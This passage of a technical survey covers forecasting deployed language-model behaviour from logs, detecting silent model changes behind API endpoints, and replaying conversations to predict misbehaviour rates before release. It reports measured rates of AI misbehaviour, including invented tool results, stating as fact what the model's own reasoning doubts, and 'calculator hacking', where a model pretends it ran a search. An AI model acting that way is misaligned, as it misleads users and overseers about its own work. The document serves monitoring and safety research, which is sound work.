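The evidence for the assumptions comes from HaluEval. The prediction errors look Gaussian in the three strongest coordinates, and the average score divided by its standard deviation grows as $\sqrt L$. Neither finding is specific to linear systems. The ratio grows this way when a score accumulates over many weakly related steps, whatever system produced it, and a bell-shaped histogram does not show that errors are independent over time.

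The evidence on length is mixed. With the smallest embedding model, the error on HaluEval falls from 20 per cent over all summaries to 7.5 per cent for those of at least 150 tokens. With Llama-3, it stays at 0.6 or 0.7 per cent regardless of length, so a few summaries seem to fit the wrong system however long they are.

The theory also covers transfer between embedding models related by an approximately linear map, but this part looks wrong. Reordering the coordinates of an embedding is an exactly linear map, so the bound would guarantee full transfer, yet both papers note that reordering can ruin the fitted models.

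### Telling classes apart needs little predictive power

High classification accuracy is almost no guide to how well either matrix predicts. In the example, the correct law explains only a quarter of the variance of the next value, yet 50 tokens identify the system almost perfectly. If the multipliers were 0.1 and −0.1, the correct law would explain just 1 per cent and its forecasts would be nearly useless, but 1,000 tokens would still identify the system with an error rate below 0.4 per cent.

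The detector also takes a complete response as input and outputs a single yes or no, whereas forecasting requires choosing among a vast number of possible responses before any has been generated.

### Adding the prompt

The detector does not use the prompt. Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson added the prompt in August 2026 in *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics*, which classifies exchanges as safe or unsafe. They fit one matrix each for safe prompts, unsafe prompts, safe responses and unsafe responses. They then add the squared errors from the prompt to those from the response and take the square roots of the sums.

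The table shows results with Llama-3 embeddings. The F1 score combines the share of flagged exchanges that are unsafe with the share of unsafe exchanges that the method flags.

| Dataset | Response only | Prompt and response | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 72.1% | 73.8% | 86.8% |
| BeaverTails | 77.7% | 78.7% | up to 87.3% |
| Synthetic CoT Safety | 83.0% | 83.7% | not given |

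Including the prompt raises the score by about one point, but with another embedding model it lowered the score on Aegis by one point. One reason may be that the method adds separate terms for the prompt and the response. In the paper's example, a customer asks about a missing parcel and the assistant approves a $250 refund. Each message looks harmless alone, but the combination is unsafe. A sum of separate terms cannot express this unless the embedding model processes the two texts together.

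Classification from the prompt alone comes closest to a forecast, because the prompt exists before the response does. On BeaverTails, its best F1 score is 73.1 per cent over all lengths and 83.4 per cent for texts of at least 150 tokens. The published scores imply that about 55 per cent of all exchanges and 67 per cent of the long ones are unsafe, so labelling every exchange unsafe would give F1 scores of 71 and 80 per cent. Accuracy is more informative. It is 71 per cent over all lengths, compared with 55 for that baseline, and 77 per cent for the long texts, compared with 67. The prompts therefore contain some information about whether the response will be unsafe, though this is far from predicting its content.

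These data are also evidence against the exponential theory. Accuracy on Aegis using only the response is 79.6 per cent over all lengths and 78.6 per cent for responses of at least 150 tokens.

### Conversations that settle

Language models that talk to each other for many turns sometimes drift into a characteristic way of talking. Researchers call such recurring end states attractors, by analogy with a pendulum coming to rest. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between two copies of the same model and then between different models. They embedded each response as 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remainder mostly reflected how the models argued.

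In the debates between copies, the average trajectories start close together and then separate by model. Selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended in similar regions, and the separation persisted when the models had no assigned side. Ko and Geiping also report a separation score, the mean squared distance from a model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of its own endpoints. The scores range from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping treat any value above one as evidence of separation, but the score can never fall below one, because the mean squared distance between two sets equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Two sets with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that, so the plots and repeated runs are better evidence of separation.

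When different models debated, their endpoints were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than in the debates between copies. Claude Haiku moved about 27 per cent of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67 per cent. Models also moved off the line joining the two usual endpoints, by 73 to 89 per cent of the distance between those endpoints. Some of this movement must be ordinary variation between runs, but it means that a weighted average of the two usual endpoints would be a poor forecast of where a mixed debate ends.

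### How easily a settled loop moves

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, measured how much inserted text it takes to change where such a process ends up. GPT-4o mini continued its own text for 30 steps, seeing only the last 12,000 characters. Kaplanski embedded the recent text, sorted it into 12 clusters, and compared the final clusters of runs with and without passages inserted from other runs of the same loop.

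Random sampling alone caused two undisturbed runs from the same starting text to end in different clusters 34.7 per cent of the time. The effect of inserted text has to be judged against that baseline.

| Inserted tokens | Ended in a different cluster from the undisturbed run | Changed cluster at once and stayed there |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 3.5% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 13.0% |
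| 400 | 67.0% | 16.0% |

Most of the disturbed runs therefore ended somewhere else and did not stay where the insertion first sent them. The results depended heavily on how much of the history the model kept in context. With a limit of 12,000 characters, the inserted text dropped out of context within 10 to 15 steps, and about 36 per cent of runs with a 400-token insertion left their original cluster at once and were still outside it at the end. With the whole history in context, that share reached half for insertions of about 400 tokens and 75 to 80 per cent for insertions of 1,500.

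The baseline also gives an upper bound on any forecaster's accuracy. If runs from a given start end in cluster $i$ with probability $p_i$, two runs agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. The best possible forecast is right with probability $\max_i p_i$, which lies between that sum and its square root. The runs agreed 65.3 per cent of the time, so a forecast from the starting text alone could be right at most about 81 per cent of the time, even with perfect knowledge of the model.

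In some loops, the first part of a run helps predict how it ends. Kaplanski trained a classifier to predict the final cluster from the state at step 10 and tested it on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. Accuracy passed the 70 per cent threshold only for the continuation loop. It was 34 per cent for a simulated dialogue between a user and an assistant.

### Small differences that stay hidden

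Responses can diverge even without random sampling. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters that always chose the highest-scoring token. They made a tiny change to the prompt's numerical embedding and compared the resulting texts.

In about 90 per cent of pairs, the two runs first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and entered the context, and the runs separated quickly. The identical requests that diverged at temperature zero because of rounding differences followed the same pattern.

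In classical chaos, a small error grows smoothly as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the Lyapunov exponent. A forecaster who knows $\lambda$ can calculate how long a measurement of given accuracy remains useful. Jaca and colleagues could not estimate a reliable exponent because the growth came in jumps, so they instead counted the tokens before the two texts first differed. A forecaster cannot see such a jump coming from a text log, because the texts are identical until it happens. A linear model would not reproduce the jump, because halving a disturbance in a linear system halves its effect at every step.

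They also limited how many previous tokens the model could attend to. With some windows of intermediate length, the altered prompt left the window before any token changed, so the runs never diverged, but with longer windows they did. The full experiment used only one small model, but its results, like Kaplanski's, suggest that memory is important. An initial window taken from a log should therefore cover everything the model can still attend to, not just the last few turns.

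### How far ahead a log could predict

In a stable linear model, the effect of the starting point fades. If each step multiplies a deviation from the long-run average by 0.9, only 12 per cent of it remains after 20 steps, and the forecast is close to that average. For a conversation that settles, this may be a good forecast of tone or style, but it depends mostly on where the AI system's conversations usually end and hardly on the current one. Settled conversations also add little variety to a log, since their windows resemble one another.

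Exact wording is predictable over a much shorter horizon, only until the first token that could plausibly have been different. The horizon for topics and broad types of response is in between, and Kaplanski's loops suggest that sampling alone makes them uncertain within 30 steps.

A forecaster following a live conversation can restart the forecast after every turn, using the words the model produced. This removes the accumulated divergence, but the model's next response and the user's reply to it are still uncertain. None of these experiments included human users, who can change the subject at any turn and move the conversation out of the region where it had settled.

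## Changes in the model and changes in its inputs

When once-accurate forecasts get worse, engineers often say that the system has drifted. This can mean either an *input shift*, in which users start sending different messages to an unchanged model, or a *model change*, in which the provider alters the served system, for example by updating its weights or rewriting its system prompt. Only a model change breaks time-invariance, but the two can look alike in a log.

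### One symptom, two causes

Suppose a model refuses 2 per cent of cooking questions and 20 per cent of medical ones. If the share of medical questions rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the overall refusal rate rises from 3.8 to 11 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed. The provider could cause the same rise by making the model more cautious, with no change in the questions. Comparing refusal rates within each topic helps to distinguish the two causes, but not conclusively, because the medical questions may have shifted from vitamins to overdoses.

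The heated room example shows how much harm each failure does. The seven-hour record contains only inputs of 0 and 1, and the room is now 4 degrees warmer than the air outside. In the last two rows, the room keeps 0.8 of its warmth each hour, up from 0.5 during the recording, perhaps because someone insulated the walls.

| System | Change since the recording | Planned inputs | Forecast | Actual |
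|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear heater | New inputs | 2, −1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Squared heater | New inputs | 2, −1 | 4, 1 | 6, 4 |
| Linear heater | Coefficient now 0.8 | 2, −1 | 4, 1 | 5.2, 3.16 |
| Squared heater | Coefficient now 0.8 | 1, 0 | 3, 1.5 | 4.2, 3.36 |

In an exactly linear system with sufficient data, an input shift doesn't make the forecast less accurate, because the lemma holds for inputs of any size. Noise makes forecasts for shifted inputs less reliable, since large weights on the recorded data magnify its errors. In a nonlinear system, an input shift can make the forecast badly wrong even if the data are noise-free.

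After a model change, the forecast is wrong for both heaters. With the linear heater, the insulated room reaches 0.8×4 + 2 = 5.2 degrees and then 0.8×5.2 − 1 = 3.16, but the forecast from the record is still 4 and then 1.

With an exact record of a linear system, a forecaster can notice this after one hour by making the initial window one hour longer than the lag. No weights can then reproduce an input of 2 at 4 degrees followed by a temperature of 5.2, because every combination of recorded windows that matches the input and starting temperature gives 4 degrees next. This check fails on a language model's log once randomness and nonlinearity have given the matrix of windows full rank, because every history then has weights that match it.

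### What can change behind an endpoint

Customers reach a commercial model through an endpoint, the address to which their software sends requests. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes what can change behind it. The provider can train the weights further, replace the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it, or store the weights with fewer digits to save money (quantisation). It can also change the system prompt, the safety filters, the tools, the document retrieval, the computation allowed per response, or the rules that route requests to servers. New inference software or hardware can alter the responses too.

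The table lists some documented cases, several of them from Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed accounts of its own faults. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs from August and September 2025, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three problems in its coding assistant in spring 2026.

| What changed | Case | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months | Abraham and Bucknall |
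| Quantisation | Together AI serves gpt-oss-120b in a stated four-bit format, while Groq does not disclose its precision | Abraham and Bucknall |
| Routing | An error affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour | InfoQ |
| Inference software | A compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks | InfoQ |
| System prompt | A new instruction to write less made Claude Code worse at coding | Anthropic |
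| Default settings | Claude Code's default reasoning effort fell from high to medium | Anthropic |

While the routing error lasted, the endpoint was a mixture of two systems rather than one system that had changed at a single moment. A customer's log did not show which system had produced a given response.

### A longer conversation is a new state

A model that hasn't changed can still answer the same message differently at turn 1 and turn 20, because its state is the context, which by turn 20 contains 19 earlier turns. Time-invariance requires only that the same state and input lead to the same distribution of responses on any date. To test it, an analyst has to resend the whole conversation on a later day, since sending only the last message would put the model in a different state.

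A time-invariant system can also respond to elapsed time. If the software treats a message differently after an hour's silence, moving the entire conversation to next week doesn't change the responses, because each silence stays the same length. The length of each silence is another input, and the log captures it if it records the time of every message. A system prompt that includes today's date breaks time-invariance unless the analyst counts the date as an input.

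Whether a change is in the state or in the system depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, as one of the Claude Code problems shows. On March 26, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug caused the deletion to repeat at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. The weights were the same, and Anthropic found no fault in the API, through which other software calls the model. An analyst with a log of the full API requests would see the same model receiving shorter contexts, but an analyst with a log of only what users typed and read would see identical conversations begin to receive different responses, and would count that as a change in the model.

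### Tracking log-probabilities

The surest way to tell a model change from an input shift is to keep the input fixed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) does this with the single letter "x" as the prompt.

1. Send the prompt several times, each time requesting one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Do the same at a later date.
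2. Average each token's log-probability within each of the two sets of responses. If a token is missing from one response's list, use the lowest value on that list in its place.
3. Compute the average absolute difference between the two sets,

$$S=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where $k$ is the number of different tokens and $\bar a_i$ is the average log-probability of token $i$.

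4. Shuffle all the responses into two random groups many times. If few shuffles give a difference as large as $S$, the model has probably changed.

For example, if two tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.4 and −1.2 before and −0.5 and −1.0 after, $S$ is 0.15. The repetition is necessary because rounding makes log-probabilities fluctuate even when the model is the same.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned some copies (trained them further on new examples) and deleted weights or added noise in others. The accuracy score in the next table is the chance that a changed model gets a larger test value than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5. The costs are for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

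| Method | Accuracy score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The method's advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the method costs far less. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. It had more trouble with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a few small added matrices. In one model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

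Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
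| Four others | 17 | 4.6 | 3 |

All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because anyone can download the weights. No provider confirmed a change. Chauvin and colleagues had contacted four providers about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

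At the average rate, the OpenAI endpoints would have had about six changes, so finding none is unlikely to be luck. But the field study used a much higher threshold than the laboratory test. It counted a change only if $S$ exceeded 1, meaning that token probabilities moved by an average factor of about 2.7, and was also far above the endpoint's usual fluctuations. The study would probably have missed a single step of fine-tuning on any endpoint.

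The method works only where the provider returns log-probabilities. In 2025, 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, did so (164 of 710). They returned between 5 and 20 values per token. Providers can also obstruct the test unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI set a minimum of 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each measurement more expensive.

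### Tracking the tokens alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only output text, which every endpoint returns. The method looks for *border inputs*, prompts after which two tokens are practically tied as the most likely next token.

When two tokens tie for most likely, the output at a very low temperature is extremely sensitive to changes in the model. Suppose a small update raises one of the two equal logits by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, and it would take about 160,000 samples to see a difference of two standard errors. At a temperature of 0.001, the probability rises from 50 to 99.995 per cent, and a few samples are enough to detect the change. If one token's logit had been 2 higher than the other's from the start, the same update would have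 no visible effect at the low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general result: as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any small change in the weights if there is a tie, and shrinks to zero if there is none.

Limited numerical precision makes exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find ties, Chauvin and colleagues send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep the prompts whose three answers are not all the same. They record 50 responses to each of five such prompts as a reference. To check the model later, they collect only three new responses per prompt and compare the token frequencies with the reference.

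This method scored 0.90 on the altered copies of open models and cost $2.20 a year, while the best earlier method that did not use log-probabilities scored 0.88 and cost $67. Border inputs were found on 78 per cent of 131 commercial endpoints. They have to be found separately for each model, because a border input for one model is no more likely than chance to be a border input for another.

In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found lasting changes at eight. One matched Together AI's public announcement that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. This is better confirmation than the earlier study obtained, but it is only one case. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, but the endpoints and thresholds differ from those of the first study, so this rate does not show that changes have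 become more frequent.

### From an alarm to a description

A change in the response to "x" does not show how the model now treats a medical question. Neither method distinguishes new weights from new server software. One of the 37 suspected changes altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, which Chauvin and colleagues attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts text to tokens. The probe cannot detect some other changes. The Claude Code bug, for example, appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, in a product built on an API that was working normally.

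Benchmarks come closer to describing behaviour. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared versions of ChatGPT on several of them. Chauvin and colleagues object that this approach takes thousands of queries, and that the versions were already known to be different, so the study could not show whether an endpoint advertised as serving a fixed model actually does so. A later project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

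Benchmark scores can also mislead about how a model's behaviour has changed. If a test asks whether numbers are prime and all of them are, a model that switches from always answering "prime" to always answering "not prime" falls from 100 per cent to zero, although it could never tell primes from other numbers. A score can also drop because the model starts formatting its answers in a way that the marking software rejects.

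Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 logged Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls (InfoQ, 2026). She found that the assistant had become more likely to edit code without studying it first, and that it reasoned less deeply. The logs can't rule out a change in inputs, because users may have brought different tasks. In this case, the lower default effort and the deleted reasoning that Anthropic described are plausible causes. Anthropic's internal tests at first failed to reproduce the complaints, and only a broader set later showed that the instruction to write less had reduced one score by 3 per cent.

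### Pinned versions and divided logs

The simplest protection against model changes is to request a version that the provider promises not to alter. All nine model developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered versions, and five document how to pin a fixed one. Many customers instead use a general name, which the provider can point to a newer model, and only two of the nine publish which model each name currently refers to. None lets outsiders verify that the model behind the endpoint is the one the provider evaluated. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, comes closest because it identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents.

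A pinned version is also available only for a limited time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, and Amazon's cloud service planned to offer it for another 143 days. A customer who follows a model from one host to another may get different filters or a different level of quantisation, and so a different system. The terms of six of the nine developers also restrict benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage independent monitoring.

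If the model does change, the analyst should divide the log at that point. Suppose the heated room is insulated partway through the log. After an hour with the heater off, a room that started 1 degree above the outside temperature is still 0.5 degrees above it before the insulation is added, and 0.8 degrees above it afterward. Subtracting the first history from the second gives a history in which the room starts at the outside temperature and warms by 0.3 degrees with the heater off. A matrix that combines the two records therefore allows every forecast, as happened with the squared heater.

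Least squares avoids this but gives a coefficient between those of the two rooms. If the heating is random and each room supplies half of a long record, the estimated coefficient is about 0.70. The forecasts are then 4.8 and 2.4 degrees, which are wrong for both the old room and the new one.

Dividing a log can leave very little data in each part. The Claude Code problems began or ended on six dates in 2026: March 4, March 26, April 7, April 10, April 16 and April 20. Cutting the log at each date leaves five pieces between the first and the last, the shortest three days long. Because Anthropic reversed the changes, an analyst can use the lemma for several records to combine the data from before March with the data from after April 20, provided that the reversals restored the earlier system.

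### How much old data to keep

When changes are gradual or their dates are unknown, engineers use a sliding window of the log, adding each new observation and dropping the oldest. The columns of the matrix are shorter windows taken from within this one. Baros, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, point out that refreshing the matrix is necessary for a time-varying system but of little use for an LTI system, which the original data already describe completely. Kernel methods for nonlinear systems also need updated data when the system changes. According to *Data-driven Kernel-based Predictive Control with Stability and Robustness Guarantees* (2026), a fixed set of recorded examples gradually loses relevance as machinery ages or loads change.

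Jin and Coulson (2025), in *Online Subspace Learning on Flag Manifolds for System Identification*, simulated a system whose law changed abruptly from order two to order three at step 100. A predictor that updated its estimate of the trajectory space from the latest 20 short windows soon followed the new system, while one that kept the original data did not. They chose the dimensions of the estimated space after seeing which worked best, and a wider range of dimensions gave larger errors. In a separate test, an estimate based only on the latest observation never recovered properly from a sudden change, because one observation contains too little information to identify a new space.

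To illustrate the compromise, suppose a refusal rate is about 30 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. The log gains 100 requests a day, and the analyst estimates today's rate from the average over the preceding days.

| Days kept | Error from outdated data | Error from random sampling | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4 points | 1.7 points | 1.8 points |
| 16 | 0.9 points | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
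| 60 | 3.1 points | 0.6 points | 3.1 points |

Sixteen days is the best choice here for estimating a single number, and it would be shorter if the change were faster or the service busier. But a linear forecast from embeddings needs thousands of independent windows, and on a quiet service the model may change before the log contains that many.

Recent data can also be plentiful but lack variety. If the heater was off all night, a record of the last seven hours shows only how the room cools, and no weights can reproduce a plan to heat it in the morning. Likewise, a log of the last 30 days may contain no questions about tax returns, although last spring's log was full of them. If the model hasn't changed since then, discarding the older log gains nothing and leaves the analyst unprepared for the next tax season. Keeping old, varied data therefore protects against shifts in the inputs, but it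 also keeps records that a change in the model may have made obsolete.

Controllers can avoid this conflict by varying the inputs they send to the system as they run. The method in *Online learning of data-driven controllers for unknown switched linear systems* (2021) keeps its inputs persistently exciting and stabilises the system as long as changes are not too frequent. In the simulations of *NISE-PE Constraint* (2025), refreshing the data kept the controller from drifting off target but made the inputs and outputs oscillate constantly. An analyst who only reads a log cannot use this approach, because they cannot vary the inputs.

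A lack of variety in the inputs can even look like a change in the model. *Distances between finite-horizon linear behaviors* (2025) detects anomalies by measuring the angles between the space spanned by recent windows and a reference space. With two-hour windows, the angle between the old room's space and the insulated room's is about 10 degrees. But if the heater stays off, the recent windows span a smaller space than the reference, and a measure that counts a difference in dimension registers a change although the room hasn't changed. With enough noise, both spaces fill every available dimension, and the distance is zero whether or not the room has changed.

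Another approach is to model the change itself. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* lists versions of the lemma for linear time-varying systems as well as the parameter-varying ones mentioned earlier. A law that may change in any way at any time can't be learned from one past record, so these versions need repeated experiments or some knowledge of what drives the change. In *Fundamental Lemma for Data-Driven Analysis of Linear Parameter-Varying Systems* (2021), that knowledge comes from a measured quantity called the scheduling variable. If the room keeps 0.5 of its warmth without shutters and 0.8 with them, one record can cover both conditions as long as it includes the position of the shutters. For a language model, a logged version name or reasoning-effort setting could be the scheduling variable, but the log would have no data on a newly released version.

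Chiuso, Dörfler and Moffat (2026), in *Forgetting While Remembering, an Invariant Online Data-Driven Predictive Control Formulation*, let the data determine how quickly to discard the past. They model the system's coefficients $\theta_t$ as

$$\theta_{t+1}=\alpha\,\theta_t+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is random and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=1$ the system never changes and all data count equally. With $\alpha=0.99$, only 37 per cent of an old coefficient carries over after 100 steps. The method adjusts $\alpha$ after each observation according to how well it predicted that observation. As old data lose their influence, the estimate returns to a prior, a general assumption made in advance, such as that the system is stable and responds smoothly. This keeps the estimate reasonable when recent data are weak. In simulation the controller followed a system that moved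 gradually between two very different laws, but only when it also took the uncertainty of its estimates into account.

For a language model, the analyst could use the estimate from before a change as the prior, which assumes that most behaviour survives an update. Chiuso and colleagues also plan to study *directional forgetting*, which discards old information only in the directions that new data cover. The analyst would then keep using last spring's tax questions until new ones arrived, but would still not know whether the current model answers them the same way.

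## Forecasting a deployed model from logs without assuming linearity

The surest way to find out how the current model answers last spring's tax questions is to send it those questions again. The analyst takes the questions from the log and the answers from the model, and needs no theory of how the questions lead to the answers. OpenAI forecasts the behaviour of new models this way, using ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Other researchers train a second model to forecast the first, which saves queries later but requires many at the start.

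### Replaying conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes an OpenAI method called deployment simulation. The method uses conversations that people had with an older model $Y$ to forecast how a new model $X$ will behave.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest.
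2. Have the new model write the next response, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any of interest to the list.
4. Have another language model, with fixed instructions, label the responses for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, label $X$'s real responses with the same instructions and compare.

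The forecast for category $c$ is $r_c(X\to Y)$, the rate at which the new model $X$ misbehaves in that category when replayed on $Y$'s conversations. It estimates $r_c(X)$, the rate after $X$ is released. If $X$ invents a tool's result in 400 of 200,000 replayed conversations, the forecast is 200 per 100,000 responses.

Each replayed conversation corresponds to the lemma's initial window and planned input. The lemma's method would then compute the next output from recorded outputs, whereas deployment simulation runs the new model to produce it. Deployment simulation uses the log only as a source of realistic inputs, so it requires the ability to query the new model.

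Querying the model removes most of the lemma's conditions. Responses may be random and may depend on the conversation in any way, and $X$ need not be the same system as $Y$. A replay needs inputs in the same proportions as future traffic, so the sample should include near-identical requests as often as users send them. This requirement replaces persistent excitation, which requires inputs to vary in every direction but not to resemble future ones. The method also assumes that the replay reproduces real operating conditions and that the labels are accurate. It predicts a rate over all traffic, but gives only a single random draw for any one conversation.

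Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in their "Thinking" versions. The rates cover only ChatGPT conversations from users who allow their data to be used to improve models, and exclude Enterprise accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

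### How close the forecasts came

The forecasts cover 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on April 20. The team did not look at the outcomes until the next day, so it made the revised forecasts without knowing the results, though not entirely before the release. It later corrected two errors in the registered baselines, and each correction made them harder to beat.

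They measure the error of a forecast as

$$\max\left(\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual}},\ \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}}\right),$$

so forecasting 10 when the answer is 15 gives an error of 1.5, and so does the reverse. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 across the forecasts, with the worst ones roughly ten times larger. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses.

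| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

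Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts. But some of these behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so even a crude method would get a high correlation. Williams and colleagues also made two comparisons with other forecasts, which are more informative.

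The first alternative is a type of test that OpenAI already used for launch decisions, consisting of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The team converted its scores to rates with a line fitted to three earlier models. The test exists for nine of the categories, and deployment simulation predicted the actual rate more closely in six of them. Over three releases, 13 rates in these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them and the older test for 7.

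The second alternative is to forecast that nothing will change, which needs only the previous model's log. This forecast was much harder to beat than the first. Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, and the registered test of overall accuracy showed no advantage for simulation ($p=0.66$). Both methods had a median error of about 1.5, calculated from the published rates, so for a typical behaviour the old model's log was as good a guide as replaying the conversations with the new model.

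Williams and colleagues point out that simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split makes the simulation look better than it is, because a forecast of no change must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group, and nobody knows before a release which group a category will fall into. Still, simulation can alert developers to a problem before launch, which a forecast of no change never can. For example, it correctly predicted that invented tool results would become three times as common.

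The overall test scores each forecast rate $p$ by

$$-\tfrac1N\big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $K$ is the number of flagged responses among $N$. This gives common behaviours more weight than rare ones. The gain from the forecast of invented tool results was smaller than the combined losses on doubtful facts and calculator hacking, so three categories largely decided the result.

There is less evidence about how well the search finds new misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of the simulated responses would have found it before release. It is the only new kind of misalignment the team knows of in this ChatGPT traffic, so the search could be tested on only one case. A search of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. If such a search catches everything that occurs at least ten times, it would almost certainly have found any new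 behaviour with a rate above 2.9 per 100,000, since 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

### Where the errors came from

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, either because the replay differed from real operation or because GPT-5.2's users had different conversations from GPT-5.4's. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any gap between the rate in this replay and the real rate comes from the replay environment, while any gap between this replay and the one on GPT-5.2's conversations comes from the change in conversations, which is an input shift.

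Suppose the real rate is 40, replaying the model's own conversations gives 10, and replaying the older conversations gives 15. The environment then lowers the rate by a factor of 4 and using older conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about 2.7. The two errors partly cancel, as they sometimes did in the study.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was sampling software that differed from the production version, and has since fixed this.

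Errors from the conversations were smaller but may be harder to remove. In a typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long stretch of traffic and now think the most recent conversations would have been better. The replay also generates only the next response, so the earlier responses in each conversation still come from the old model. Simulating several turns did not clearly improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

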